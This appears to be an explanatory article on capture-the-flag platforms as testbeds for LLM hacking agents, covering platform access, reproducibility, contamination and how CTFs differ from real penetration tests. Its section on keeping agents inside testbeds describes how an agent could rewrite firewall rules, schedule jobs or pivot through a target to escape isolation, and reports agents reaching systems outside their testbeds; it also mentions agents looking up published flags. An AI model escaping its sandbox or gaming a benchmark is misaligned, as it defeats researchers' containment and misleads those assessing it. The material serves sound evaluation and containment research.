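# Capture-the-flag platforms as testbeds for LLM hacking agents, and how well they represent real penetration testing

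## What CTF challenges, penetration tests and LLM hacking agents are

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a deliberately vulnerable program, website or computer containing a secret piece of text, the flag, which players obtain by breaking in. Hackers have played such challenges as a sport at least since 1996, when the DEF CON conference held the first widely known contest, and universities and companies use them for teaching and recruitment. Since 2023, researchers have also used them to measure how well large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can attack computers. A penetration test is a professional, authorised attack on an organisation's systems, within an agreed scope, that ends in a report of weaknesses. Much of the interest in CTF scores rests on the assumption that a model that does well on the challenges would also do well in a penetration test.

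### The flag and the CTF formats

A flag is usually a line of text in a fixed pattern, such as the contest's name followed by random characters in braces. The challenge's author puts it where a visitor without special access cannot read it, such as in a protected file or an encrypted message. A player who gets the flag submits it, and a program compares it with the stored copy and awards the points. No judge has to study how the player got it, and a lucky guess is practically impossible. The same method therefore works for a contest with more than a thousand teams and for a researcher running several models on dozens of tasks overnight.

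Checking only for the flag is convenient but loses information. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on LLM hacking prototypes from 2023 to May 2025. All of them recorded a yes-or-no success rate, but only six tracked the intermediate steps. An agent that finds the flaw but gets the last command wrong receives the same yes-or-no score as one that never finds the flaw. A correct flag also doesn't show how the player obtained it.

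CTFs come in several formats. In a Jeopardy-style CTF, players face separate challenges in categories such as web, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In a typical cryptography challenge, the player gets a message encrypted with a badly chosen key, works out the key and decrypts the message to find the flag. Organisers like the format because it scales to many participants and is easy to score, though Happe and Cito note that it loses some realism.

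In an attack-defence CTF, teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. For example, each team might receive an identical server running the same flawed chat service. Each team must repair its own copy and keep it running, while using the flaw to steal flags from teams that haven't yet repaired theirs. This format is closer to a real conflict and much harder to organise. Locked Shields, a NATO exercise, is a large event of this type.

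In hacking, a wargame is an ordered series of levels. For example, the player might log in to a server with the account for level one and look for a hidden file containing the password for level two. Each password is the flag for one level and lets the player log in to the next. The site OverTheWire hosts several wargames.

A machine is a whole vulnerable computer that the player takes over step by step. It is normally a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one. For example, it could be a Linux server that hosts a company website, with one flag in an ordinary user's folder and another in the administrator's. Training platforms such as TryHackMe and Hack The Box offer many machines.

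Happe and Cito divide CTFs only into Jeopardy and attack-defence. Every benchmark they reviewed was Jeopardy-style, including those made of whole machines, so nobody was defending the targets.

### A penetration test from contract to report

The next two guides were written for people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). The guide describes a penetration test as one in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways round the defences of an application, system or network. It divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

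The other guide, *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), has seven phases: pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. According to its *FAQ*, security practitioners began it in 2009 after discussing how much penetration tests were worth. Testers need not follow either scheme step by step. Scarfone and colleagues call theirs one of many acceptable schemes, and Happe and Cito cite research suggesting that testers either lack standards in some domains or do not follow the ones they have.

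**Agreement on scope.** Under PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the client and the testers agree before a test on which network addresses and domains are in scope. The testers check that the client owns them, since a mistake could mean breaking into a hospital or a government agency. If a cloud provider hosts the client's systems, the provider must also give permission. Rules of engagement set how and when the testers may attack, for example only outside business hours. Testing must not begin until the client has signed a permission-to-test document. The parties also agree on a goal, which PTES ties to damage the client's business could suffer, a broader concern than finding unpatched computers.

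**Reconnaissance.** The testers now collect information about the target, which PTES calls intelligence gathering and NIST puts under discovery. They look up host names and addresses, scan each computer for services, note its software versions, and may search the organisation's web servers for employees' names and contact details. They also do threat modelling at this early stage, working out which attackers and assets matter to the client. Under PTES's *Threat Modeling*, they include the model in the final report so that the risk scores fit the organisation.

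**Vulnerability analysis.** The testers check the services, applications and operating systems they have found against databases of known flaws and their own experience. Many of these flaws have a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of flaws in real software, with a standard identifying number. Automatic scanners can do this comparison quickly. Scarfone and colleagues point out that a person is much slower but can find new or obscure flaws that a scanner misses.

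**Exploitation.** A flaw reported by a scanner may not be exploitable, so in the attack phase the testers try to use it. If one attempt proves impossible, they move to another. A successful attempt often gives the attacker less than full control, such as the permissions of a minor account. The attacker may then need privilege escalation, which means gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *Credential Access (TA0006)*, says attackers commonly do this by exploiting system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. On Linux, the highest level of permission is "root".

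In **post-exploitation**, the testers assess the value of a computer they have broken into. According to PTES's *Post Exploitation*, this depends on how sensitive the machine's data are and how useful it is for getting further into the network. Moving from one compromised computer to others in the same network is called lateral movement. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that attackers may do this by installing their own remote-access tools or by using legitimate passwords with the network's ordinary tools, which may be stealthier.

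Many companies use Active Directory, a set of directory services from Microsoft, to manage their network accounts. Its best-known component stores information about users and devices, verifies their credentials and defines their access rights, as Microsoft explains in *Describe the concept of directory services and Active Directory*. A server that runs this component is called a domain controller. Domain controllers are obvious targets because an attacker who takes control of one can potentially control every computer that relies on it.

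Each new foothold reveals new targets, and the testers go back to discovery. Scarfone and colleagues draw this as a loop between the discovery and attack phases, and say that most penetration tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. In an assumed breach test, the tester skips the break-in and starts inside the network, perhaps with an ordinary employee's account, to show the client how far an intruder could get from there.

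A client's network has no flags, so testers need some other proof of what they reached. PTES suggests taking a screenshot of a database's structure and file permissions to show that the records were accessible, rather than opening them. Testers also keep a list of what they did to each compromised system and undo their changes where they can.

A penetration test ends with a report that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and advises the client on fixes. The testers start writing much earlier, since they keep logs and brief the client's managers during the test. A test can also measure how well the client's security staff detect an attack. Under PTES, it is a major gap if the testers finish without the staff noticing anything.

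### How an LLM agent attacks a machine

A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is a system that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Researchers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and sometimes a plan.

The scaffold first gives the model a description of the task, the target's address and a list of the tools it may use. The model produces a command. The scaffold runs it on an attacking computer and adds the output, including any error messages, to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the agent submits the flag or reaches a limit. Among the papers in Happe and Cito's review that stated a limit, it was 15 to 60 steps or 10 minutes to 48 hours.

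*Getting pwn'd by AI*, a July 2023 paper cited by all the others in that review, let a model act on a target and receive the results without a person in between, for a privilege-escalation task. PentestGPT, described a month later, still worked interactively, with human instructions and feedback. Memory was a problem from early on, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a long attack produces a lot. Researchers shortened the history, moved parts of it to an external store that the model could search, or added a separate planner to keep track of the overall strategy.

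In a hypothetical challenge, a machine simulates a small firm's web server and holds two flags. The model scans the machine and finds a website and a remote-login service. It requests the front page, whose source contains the name and version of the site's software. That version matches a CVE in the model's training data, so the model tries to exploit the flaw but gets an error. In the next round, it reads the error, adjusts the request and gets in, but only with the low-privilege account that runs the website.

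The model then looks around the machine and finds a database password in the website's settings. An employee has used the same password for remote login, so the model logs in as that employee and finds the first flag in the employee's folder. One of the machine's scheduled jobs is a backup script that runs with administrator rights, and the employee's account can edit it. The model uses the script to gain those rights and get the second flag. The scaffold submits both flags, and the run ends.

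In NIST's terms, the agent went through discovery and attack several times on one computer. If it had missed the backup script, it would have captured only one of the two flags, which would be a failure if the experiment counted only complete takeovers.

### From a score to a real engagement

A testbed is the set of targets on which researchers try an agent. A baseline is a result to compare the agent's results with, and it may come from human testers, an older agent or an ordinary scanning tool. A benchmark is a standard for measuring performance. A testbed can serve as a benchmark if it consists of separate test cases, each with its own success rate.

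Happe's work shows why the last condition matters. He and his colleagues first tested privilege escalation on lin.security, a training machine with many flaws. The models kept taking the same easy routes, so their success was little evidence that they could exploit the other flaws. For later work, the researchers built a set of virtual machines with one class of flaw in each. Baselines need similar care. Happe and Cito point out that ZAP, a web application scanner, stops after one minute by default in its baseline mode. Beating it under those conditions is weak evidence of an agent's ability.

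Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Happe and Cito take this to mean how closely an offensive-security benchmark approximates practitioners' real work and challenges. A set of cryptography puzzles might measure skill at cryptography very well and still be a poor measure of penetration testing. The benchmarks they reviewed typically mapped each task to a scheme such as MITRE ATT&CK, but none showed how much of the discipline the tasks covered. An agent's 80% success rate on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show what share of a tester's job it can do.

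Capturing a flag does not prove that an agent carried out the attack. Many challenges have a write-up, a published account of how someone solved them. If the challenge or its solution was in the model's training data, the result suffers from contamination, and Happe and Cito expect any public testbed to end up in training data eventually. An agent with internet access can also find a published flag or write-up during the test, which is called solution lookup. Even if the agent did carry out the attack, inferring from its score how it would do in a real engagement means assuming that its success carries over from familiar machines to unfamiliar ones, from a single computer to a company network, and from a laboratory network to a client with working systems and a signed scope.

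Happe and Cito cite studies in which people applied techniques from CTF exercises in real penetration tests, which gives some reason to expect a connection between the two. However, those studies are about human learners, who bring much more to the job than what they learned on practice machines. Researchers have to test agents directly to find out whether they can also apply CTF techniques in real penetration tests.

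## The platforms compared, and what cloud or local hosting does to an experiment

Researchers often test hacking agents on targets from platforms that train people. Happe and Cito found eight sources of targets in the papers they reviewed. Five are platforms (TryHackMe, Hack The Box, picoCTF, OverTheWire and VulnHub), and three are targets that anyone can download (Metasploitable 2, lin.security and Game of Active Directory, or GOAD). Their table labels each source "Cloud" or "VM" (virtual machine), which roughly indicates whether a researcher can keep a copy of the target, and so whether someone else could run the same test a year later.

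### What the platforms offer

The company TryHackMe runs a training site made up of "rooms". A guided room explains a technique while the player tries it, and a challenge room leaves the player to work alone. *Best CTF Platforms for Penetration Testers*, a promotional post TryHackMe published in June 2026, lists challenges from easy to hard and an 89-room course for junior penetration testers. Players can attack from the AttackBox, a computer with the usual tools that they control through a browser. The two kinds of room would test an agent very differently. If the scaffold passes a guided room's text to the model, the model gets part of the method along with the task.

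Hack The Box is best known for its machines, which the University of New Haven's *Resources* page describes as "cloud-hosted vulnerable machines to hack". It also has single puzzles called Challenges and defensive exercises called Sherlocks, in which the player investigates an attack. In Dark Embargo, a recent Challenge, the player finds a freight company's website reduced to one maintenance page and has to get into the server behind it. Machines usually take more steps. According to Hack The Box's *New exclusive content available on business plans*, the player of a machine called Oyako must break in through a web application, then move from the domain controller of a subsidiary Windows domain to that of its parent domain. Challenges can also take more than one step, as in BlueTide Marine, where the player must combine two flaws.

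Hack The Box advertises more than 1,500 labs on its home page, *Cyber Mastery*. Its labs section includes defensive exercises called Sherlocks, 150 of which came together from another training site, LetsDefend, so the figure probably overstates the number of targets to attack. A paper that reports results "on Hack The Box" therefore needs to specify which kind of task the agent attempted.

Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF is an educational site with Jeopardy-style puzzles. In *HackSynth*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2024) counted more than 300 of them and used 120 to test an agent. The site lists each puzzle's category and difficulty. Among the 120 puzzles tested, 104 came with hints, such as a pointer to a useful tool, and an experimenter has to decide whether the agent may read them.

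OverTheWire's wargames get harder from level to level. *Vulnerable webapps and VMs for penetration testing practice* (Fortuna, 2020) describes access as totally free. Muzsai and colleagues took 80 levels from four of the wargames and had to sort them into categories themselves. Bandit teaches basic Linux commands, Natas covers websites, Leviathan covers flawed programs and file permissions, and Krypton covers cryptography. Each level gives the password for the next, so an agent that fails one can't continue unless the researcher supplies the password.

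VulnHub is a collection of downloadable machines by many authors. The player usually starts with no access and tries to become root. OffSec, the security-training company that backs the site, has promised to keep everything on it free. Fortuna usually found a link to walkthroughs for the machines he looked at. According to VulnHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site publishes no ranking of players because anyone can read the solutions.

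It is unclear whether VulnHub still adds machines. Bulaon dates one of its later entries, Matrix-Breakout: 2 Morpheus, to late 2022, and the web address in miao-sec's walkthrough, *Matrix-Breakout-2-Morpheus*, shows it was entry number 757. If VulnHub has added few machines since then, its collection runs old software, and the walkthroughs have had years to get into training data.

Each of the three ready-made targets has a narrower purpose. Metasploitable 2 is a Linux machine with many flaws. Rapid7 (2012) said in its announcement that these were mostly in the operating system and network services, unlike the flaws in other practice machines, which had specially written vulnerable applications. The lin.security machine is for practising privilege escalation on Linux. GOAD, from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, is a small company network with five Windows servers and 30 Active Directory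 users.

| Source | Operator or publisher | Tasks | Guidance and difficulty | Access and price | Write-ups | Where the target runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TryHackMe | TryHackMe | Guided rooms and unguided challenges | Step by step in guided rooms; easy to hard | Free tier and subscriptions | The company advises players to publish after a challenge retires | Company's servers |
| Hack The Box | Hack The Box | Machines; separately, single Challenges and defensive Sherlocks | Difficulty labels; separate courses in its Academy | Free tier; subscription for retired machines; some content only for businesses | Many for retired machines | Company's servers |
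| picoCTF | Carnegie Mellon University | Jeopardy-style puzzles | Hints for many puzzles; difficulty labels | Free | Players publish them | University's servers, though many puzzles are files to download |
| OverTheWire | OverTheWire community | Wargames | Levels get harder in order | Free | Players publish them | Operator's servers, through remote login or the web |
| VulnHub | OffSec | Whole machines | Depends on each machine's author | Free download | Linked from the machines' entries | User's own computer |
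| Metasploitable 2 | Rapid7 | One Linux machine with many flaws | Guide to some of the flaws; no grading | Free download | The guide includes a walkthrough | User's own computer |
| lin.security | Available through VulnHub | Linux privilege escalation | One machine with several routes | Free download | Available online | User's own computer |
| GOAD | Orange Cyberdefense | Windows network with Active Directory | Partial map of attack paths; no grading | Free download | Partial map of attack paths | User's own computers |

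A platform that is free for people may not allow programs to play. Some picoCTF puzzles need a separate server for each player, which takes far more computing power than a file to download, so the site makes players pass a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block programs) before it creates one. Muzsai and colleagues thought it would be unethical to bypass the CAPTCHA, so they left those puzzles out. Their benchmark therefore covers only the part of picoCTF that a program can reach without the operator's help. With a VulnHub machine, the agent attacks a computer that the researcher controls, so no platform operator has to handle the traffic. Anyone who wants to run an agent on a hosted platform should first read the current terms or ask the operator, as a penetration tester would ask a client.

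### Where the labels "Cloud" and "VM" fit badly

Happe and Cito use "Cloud" for a platform that keeps its targets on its own servers, and "VM" for a target that users can download, run and archive. Machines on cloud platforms are normally virtual machines too, and in their list of testbeds they record targets from Hack The Box as virtual machines. A downloaded machine could run on a rented server and still count as local here, because the researcher controls it and has a complete copy.

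OverTheWire is labeled "Cloud", and its operators do run the servers, but players need no special software from the platform. Muzsai and colleagues connected to every level with ssh, a program for logging in to a remote computer, or curl, which fetches web pages. For most of the models they tried, curl and a version of ssh that enters the password automatically made up more than 90% of the commands. This suits an agent, which can play using only text commands. However, researchers can't copy the server to archive it.

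The remote connection also affected how much useful output the agent saw. HackSynth, the agent, kept only the first part of each command's output, up to a character limit. On OverTheWire, that output always began with standard connection text, which used up part of the limit. The final limits were 250 characters for picoCTF and 500 for OverTheWire. An agent with the same limit on both sites might have done worse on OverTheWire because it saw less of the useful output.

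Whether picoCTF counts as cloud or local depends on the puzzle. In one type, the player downloads an image and extracts text hidden in it. The image contains everything needed, so anyone who saves it can run the puzzle locally. InterCode-CTF, an earlier benchmark, stores 100 picoCTF puzzles this way, with their files and flags. When a puzzle uses a running server, the player sees only the server's replies and can't rebuild the program from them. The cloud platforms don't publish build instructions, as Happe and Cito say, but a puzzle that consists entirely of files doesn't need them. Their conclusion that nobody can reproduce the challenges locally is therefore too strong for such puzzles.

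### Changes of version and retired machines

Suppose a researcher runs a model against a hosted machine in January and it fails. In June, a newer model succeeds on what appears to be the same machine. The newer model may be better, or the operator may have updated the web server in March and removed an obstacle without telling anyone. Happe and Cito note that cloud providers don't guarantee that software versions will stay the same, and that commercial platforms typically don't describe how they set up their machines. Without a copy of January's machine, the researcher can't rule out such a change.

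One remedy is to run the old and new models against the target in the same week, so that both face the same version. This works only while the old model is available. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one comparison because its developer had withdrawn the original version. A hosted model and a hosted target can therefore both disappear, after which no one can rerun the experiment to check the paper's numbers.

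Hack The Box also routinely retires machines. *December-2024 Updates*, a help page by Diablo (2024), lists the community machines that retired between 20 October and 20 November 2024. Isozaki and colleagues, who built a benchmark from VulnHub machines, found that only premium accounts can use retired Hack The Box machines (cited in Happe and Cito). A second team can therefore repeat an experiment on a retired machine if it pays, but it has no copy of its own and can't be sure that it is testing the same version.

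Retirement also changes how much people publish about a machine. TryHackMe advises players to publish write-ups after a challenge has retired, and *HackTheBox Easy Machines*, by momenbasel, links to write-ups for more than 100 retired easy machines on Hack The Box. A current machine has fewer published solutions, but it may retire before anyone can repeat the experiment. Subscribers are more likely to keep access to a retired machine, though its solution is probably online. For a fair comparison, researchers should report the date of every run and whether the machine had retired by then.

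Contest servers can disappear even faster. Lee and colleagues looked at 192 online CTFs from January to August 2025 to see how many used CTFd, a common open-source program for running contests. They couldn't tell for 73 (38%) because the server had closed after the contest or restricted access. Some organisers may have published their challenges elsewhere, but a researcher who wants to reuse a contest's challenges should save them while it is running, if the rules allow it.

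### Flags that differ between users

On picoCTF, two players can have different flags for the same puzzle, and a flag may also change over time. This is useful in a test because an agent that copies a flag from a write-up will probably submit the wrong one. However, it also means researchers can't store a permanent answer for each puzzle.

Muzsai and colleagues dealt with this by writing a solver for each of their 200 puzzles, a small program that follows the known solution and returns the current flag. For the puzzle with the hidden text, the solver downloads the current image, extracts the text and passes it to the scoring program as the correct answer. A solver can also check the puzzle. If it stops finding the flag, something has probably changed, and the researchers can investigate before they blame the agent.

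InterCode-CTF uses stored flags, which is simpler because every team gets the same files and scoring needs no connection to picoCTF. But stored flags don't change, so once one leaks, a model that has seen it can repeat it without solving the challenge.

Changing flags make a remembered flag useless but, contrary to what Muzsai and colleagues claim, they don't prevent models from memorising the solutions during training. A model can still remember the method, which is the harder part of most puzzles. If a write-up names the tool and the password for extracting the text, the same steps will work on the next player's image. The solvers are also on GitHub with the rest of the benchmark, so later models may well train on 200 working solutions.

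A local testbed can change more than the flag. Happe and Cito suggest giving every new copy its own usernames, computer names, passwords and file paths. A model that remembered an employee's name from an old walkthrough would then find no such account and have to look for the current one. They also recommend putting canaries, unique pieces of text with no other use, in the testbed and its documentation. A model that can complete a canary has probably seen the material in training. Together, these measures make it easier to see when a model is working from memory, though neither hides the underlying flaw.

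### Resets and parallel runs

During an attack, an agent may create an account, replace a file or crash a service, which changes the target for the next run. In the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, the median number of runs per model was five. Repeated runs count as separate attempts only if the target starts each one in the same state.

A researcher using a local virtual machine can save a snapshot of its entire state and restore it before every run. On a shared server such as OverTheWire's, only the operator can do this. A hosted platform can give each player a personal copy, but its operator sets how many copies an account can have and how quickly the account can replace one. picoCTF also uses a CAPTCHA, which takes a person a few seconds to complete but stops an automated experiment completely.

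The attacking computer needs resets too. Muzsai and colleagues varied their models' temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random as it increases. At temperatures above 1.6, the agent's commands sometimes deleted essential programs or changed system settings without helping with the puzzle. At the highest temperature they tried, the agent always made its own environment unusable before getting through 100 puzzles. Without a reset, failures on later puzzles would have reflected damage done during earlier ones.

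Snapshots also make parallel runs possible, since a researcher can start ten copies of a target and give each to a different run. Some VulnHub machines have a fixed network address, so two copies of the same machine will conflict if they share a network. Each run should therefore have its own network with one attacker and one target, which also stops an agent from attacking another run's target by mistake.

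Resetting the target between runs makes a testbed somewhat less realistic. Happe and Cito mention EternalBlue, a well-known Windows attack that often fails and sometimes crashes the target. In a testbed, an agent can crash the server on its first run and succeed on its second, which counts as a success if the paper reports the best of several attempts. In a real penetration test, the crash on the first run would already have harmed the client.

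### Containers, virtual machines and missing Windows targets

The researcher also has to choose whether to run the local target in a virtual machine or a container. A container holds a program and its files but shares the host computer's kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls memory, files and access to the hardware. Because a container doesn't need its own kernel, it starts quickly and uses little memory, so a researcher can run dozens on one server.

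Windows programs need a Windows kernel, but a container on a Linux server shares the server's Linux kernel. Happe and Cito conclude that choosing containers effectively rules out Windows targets. This fits their list of testbeds, in which all four with Windows targets used virtual machines and the three that used containers had no Windows targets.

Benchmarks made of containers leave out Active Directory, an important part of real penetration testing, because it runs on Windows servers. An agent might therefore get an excellent score without having encountered a domain controller. GOAD includes Active Directory by running five complete virtual machines, but it needs far more memory and takes longer to reset than a single web application in a container.

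A task that requires the agent to become root by exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel can endanger the researcher's own computer if it runs in a container. Containers share that computer's kernel, so the flaw must be present there for the task to work, and an agent that exploits it may take over or crash the computer along with every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent can't reach the real computer's kernel unless it also finds a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine.

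Some training targets require the player to escape from a container. In one Hack The Box release, the player gains control of a container and must then break out to the host machine. A researcher could recreate this safely by putting both the container and its host inside a virtual machine. Happe and Cito recommend virtual machines for any testbed that includes attacks on the system itself. A container is usually enough for a cryptography puzzle or a simple web application.

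### How local copies go wrong

Having a copy of a target doesn't guarantee that it will still work. The best evidence comes from NYU CTF Bench, a benchmark of problems from the CSAW student competition between 2017 and 2023. Researchers can download the problems and run them on their own computers, which should solve the difficulties with cloud platforms. Lee and colleagues examined 210 problems and listed 26 for modification.

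| Problem with the local copy | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Files referred to an internal network or a web address that no longer worked | 7 | 4 repaired, 3 not |
| Instructions for building the container were missing | 9 | 6 repaired, 3 not |
| Essential files or information were missing | 5 | None repaired |
| Copy looked faulty, but the original author seemed to have intended it | 5 | Left as they were |

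The last group includes fake flags and hidden files, which may be meant to mislead the player. Excluding that group leaves 21 problems with a real fault in the copy, or 10% of the benchmark. (The paper's text gives a total of five repairs in the first group, but both the text and the detailed list identify only four.) On the unrepaired benchmark, an agent could fail up to a tenth of the problems for reasons unrelated to its ability. A correct flag for a problem with essential files missing would be suspicious, since the agent would have had little to work with.

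Lee and colleagues kept 180 of the 210 problems for their own comparison. They say they excluded the problems they couldn't recover, and they had set aside four for developing their software. Those two groups total 15 problems, but 30 are missing. The numbers would match if they had excluded all 26 problems on their list plus the four. This doesn't affect their findings about the faults, but another team would need to know exactly which 180 problems they used to reproduce the comparison.

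Download links for whole machines can also break, when files move or a domain expires on an author's own site, so VulnHub asks authors for permission to keep copies. It describes the copies as untouched and lists their checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file does. However, VulnHub's entry for Metasploitable 2 mentions a few edits to the original to allow for more features of VMware, a program for running virtual machines. Two papers that used "Metasploitable 2" may therefore have used slightly different files, and a checksum in each paper would show whether they did. Volunteers are also trying to preserve old machines. *VVMList* (jayhowye, 2026) indexes more than 1,200 by attack technique and links to a separate site that stores copies.

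Even an intact file may not run properly. VMware and VirtualBox use different virtual machine formats, and VulnHub warns that converting between them can break a machine. The conversion may attach a different virtual network card that the machine's start-up script doesn't recognise, so the machine starts normally but never appears on the network. An agent would scan the network, find nothing and run out of steps, and the experiment would record a failure. Researchers can catch this by working through a known solution by hand before the agent starts.

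A machine can get easier to hack even if its file never changes, because people keep discovering and publishing attacks on the software inside it. According to the entry in VulnHub's *Virtual Machines* for Trollcave, which simulates a small community blogging site, its creator installed all the available updates when he released it but won't update it against every future flaw in the Linux kernel. An agent today might become root with an attack that didn't exist when he designed the intended route. Comparing its result with an older agent's would then partly measure which attacks had been published in the meantime.

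Trollcave's author mentions another shortcut. Players have the whole virtual disk, so they can open it directly and read the flag without attacking anything. A platform that keeps the disk on its own servers prevents this. In a local experiment, the researcher has to store the disk where the agent can't reach it and keep solution files out of the agent's working folder.

Researchers who have their own copy of a machine still may not know all of its flaws. PenHeal, a prototype in Happe and Cito's review, used one copy of Metasploitable 2, and its paper listed ten flaws. Walkthroughs show that the machine has other kinds, so an agent that found all ten would not have found everything. GOAD has the same problem on a larger scale. Its documentation shows dozens of possible attack paths, but no complete list exists. Researchers can count the computers and accounts that an agent takes over, but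 they can't say what share of the network's flaws it found.

### Keeping an agent inside the testbed

VulnHub strongly recommends that users keep its machines off home networks, company networks and any network with internet access. The machines are easy to break into, so an outsider could use one to reach the rest of the network. They are also built by strangers, and a malicious author could make one attack the computer that runs it. An LLM agent adds another risk because nobody knows in advance which commands it will run. In 2026 tests, agents reached real systems outside their testbeds, which makes network isolation a practical requirement.

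Some ordinary network settings are unsafe when the target runs on the researcher's own computer. In one, the target shares that computer's address, and the computer forwards traffic to the target only on certain ports (numbered entry points for network services). VulnHub points out that anyone who tries the other ports will be attacking the researcher's computer. An agent that scans every port would do so within minutes. VirtualBox has a safer option called an internal network, in which virtual machines can communicate with one another but not with the computer that runs them.

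Muzsai and colleagues ran their agent's commands in a container with a firewall that allowed traffic only to the target. They found it difficult to decide where to put the firewall rules, because an agent with enough permissions can change rules inside the container, while rules outside it are safer but harder to set up on different systems. They kept the rules inside and restored them before every command. They acknowledge that the agent could still schedule a job to change the rules again later. It could also take over the target and use the target's internet connection, which the firewall would not block because the container would still be sending traffic only to the target.

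Local hosting allows stricter isolation. The scaffold often needs the internet to reach a model on a company's servers, but the computer that runs the model's commands doesn't. A researcher can put that computer on a closed network with the target and let only the scaffold communicate with both that network and the internet. An agent that takes over the target still has no route out of the network. This protection depends on the scaffold, which must never run the model's commands on its own computer.

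Full isolation is impossible with a hosted platform, because the agent has to cross the internet to reach the target. The researcher can restrict traffic to the platform's addresses, but has to trust the operator to contain anything the agent does from there. An isolated network also prevents the agent from looking up general documentation, which human players and testers do all the time. The researcher could provide saved manuals, but would have to decide in advance what the agent might need.

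### Hack The Box's AI Range

Hack The Box sells a hosted service, AI Range, for testing AI security agents in controlled environments. It launched the service in December 2025 and has since added an enterprise edition, according to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles*. The customer connects an agent and assigns it a security role. The service reports a pass or fail for each environment, a score for the role and a record of performance over time.

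A service like this removes the uncertainty about whether automated play is welcome. Hack The Box also claims that AI laboratories, government customers and large cloud providers have already stress-tested the service, and that repeated tests can prove an agent able to do a particular job to the expected standard. Help Net Security reports these claims without independent results. To support the second claim, Hack The Box would have to show that agents with high scores also do better at real work, which is the same evidence that any CTF benchmark needs.

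Hack The Box also says it regularly adds environments to reflect new flaws and attack methods. New environments make memorised solutions less useful, but they also make scores harder to compare over time. If an agent scores 60% in one quarter and 70% in the next on a different mix of environments, the agent may have improved or the mix may have become easier. Keeping some environments unchanged in every round would help to separate these explanations. On its home page, Hack The Box calls AI Range a "reinforcement learning platform", meaning one where developers can train an agent by rewarding its successes. An agent tested on environments it trained on would have an advantage that wouldn't be visible in its score, so researchers should report whether the training and test environments overlapped.

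## How penetration testers' work differs from CTF challenges

Judging how well a CTF represents a penetration test requires knowing what testers do at work, but few researchers have asked them. Most of the evidence comes from one interview study and a handful of literature reviews.

### Interviews with twelve testers

Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve people who attack clients' systems for a living. They looked for participants among security companies, conference visitors and finalists of public security challenges, and asked each interviewee to introduce them to other potential participants. All twelve were men with at least four years in IT security, mostly from Central Europe. The interviews lasted 55 minutes on average and covered how each person had learned the job, then one to three kinds of assignment in detail. Happe and Cito labelled the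 transcripts separately, compared their labels, and stopped recruiting once interviews produced no new themes.

The interviewees described five main kinds of assignment. In their list, "penetration test" means a thorough attack on a single target, often software written for that client, which is narrower than the usual meaning. OT stands for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power plants.

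| Assignment | Aim | Testers | Days | Hidden from the client's staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Check many systems for known flaws | 1 | 2–4 | Not usually |
| Penetration test | Examine one target in depth | 1–2 | 5–10 | Sometimes |
| Internal network test | Start inside the network and take control of it | 1–2 | 7–10 | Sometimes |
| OT test | Find flaws without disrupting the equipment | 1–2 | 7–10 | Never |
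| Red-teaming | Reach an agreed objective without detection | 3–4 | 30 or more | Always |

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review with experiments on 13 open-source hacking agents, cites an estimate that about 71% of penetration tests have to fit into a single week. Penetration tests also vary so much that a CTF challenge can resemble some far more than others. A web puzzle has a lot in common with an afternoon of application testing but very little with a month of red-teaming.

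Web testers told Happe and Cito that they spent most of their time on authorisation, which means checking whether users can reach data they shouldn't. A tester of a clinic's booking system, for example, might log in as a receptionist and try to open a doctor's notes. If the notes open, the tester still has to find out whether the clinic wanted receptionists to read them. Automatic tools were little help with authorisation testing. They were good at finding injection flaws, where a program runs an attacker's input as a command. But several interviewees said these flaws had become rare because modern web frameworks prevent them by default. Injection attacks now serve mostly as teaching examples. A benchmark with many injection puzzles may therefore measure a skill that testers need less often than they used to.

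None of the interviewees mentioned PTES or MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which is another reason not to take a mapping to ATT&CK as proof that a benchmark reflects testers' work.

The interviewees were fairly positive about CTFs. They used skills from each at work and in CTFs, and one said he often came across systems he knew from CTFs and could attack them straight away. They found the challenges narrow, usually about a single flaw, but considered this an efficient way to learn about that flaw. Specialists in areas such as OT found CTFs introductory and shallow.

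These opinions come from only twelve people, and recruitment may have skewed them in favour of CTFs, since finalists of public security challenges probably like CTFs more than the average tester does. Nobody watched the testers work, so the study relies on their own accounts. Other researchers can't check the labelling because Happe and Cito didn't release the transcripts, as readers could identify the speakers in such a small community.

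### The testbeds in the 2025 review

For their later review, Happe and Cito searched Google Scholar for surveys on LLMs in offensive security and followed the references to individual papers. They kept English-language papers that presented an LLM-driven prototype and tried it on a documented testbed. The resulting 19 papers covered 18 prototypes, because two described the same work on the NYU CTF benchmark. Happe and Cito discussed their themes with two professional penetration testers. Happe had co-written three of the 19 papers, so he was partly assessing his own choices, including an early testbed that he later replaced.

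In 16 of the 18 testbeds, the agent attacked one computer at a time. The other two testbeds were simulated networks. AutoAttacker, one of the 16, had a network, but each of its tasks concerned a single machine.

The review calls all of these testbeds Jeopardy-style, an odd label for GOAD, one of the two networks, because it has no separate puzzles sorted into categories. The label does indicate that none of the agents faced an opponent.

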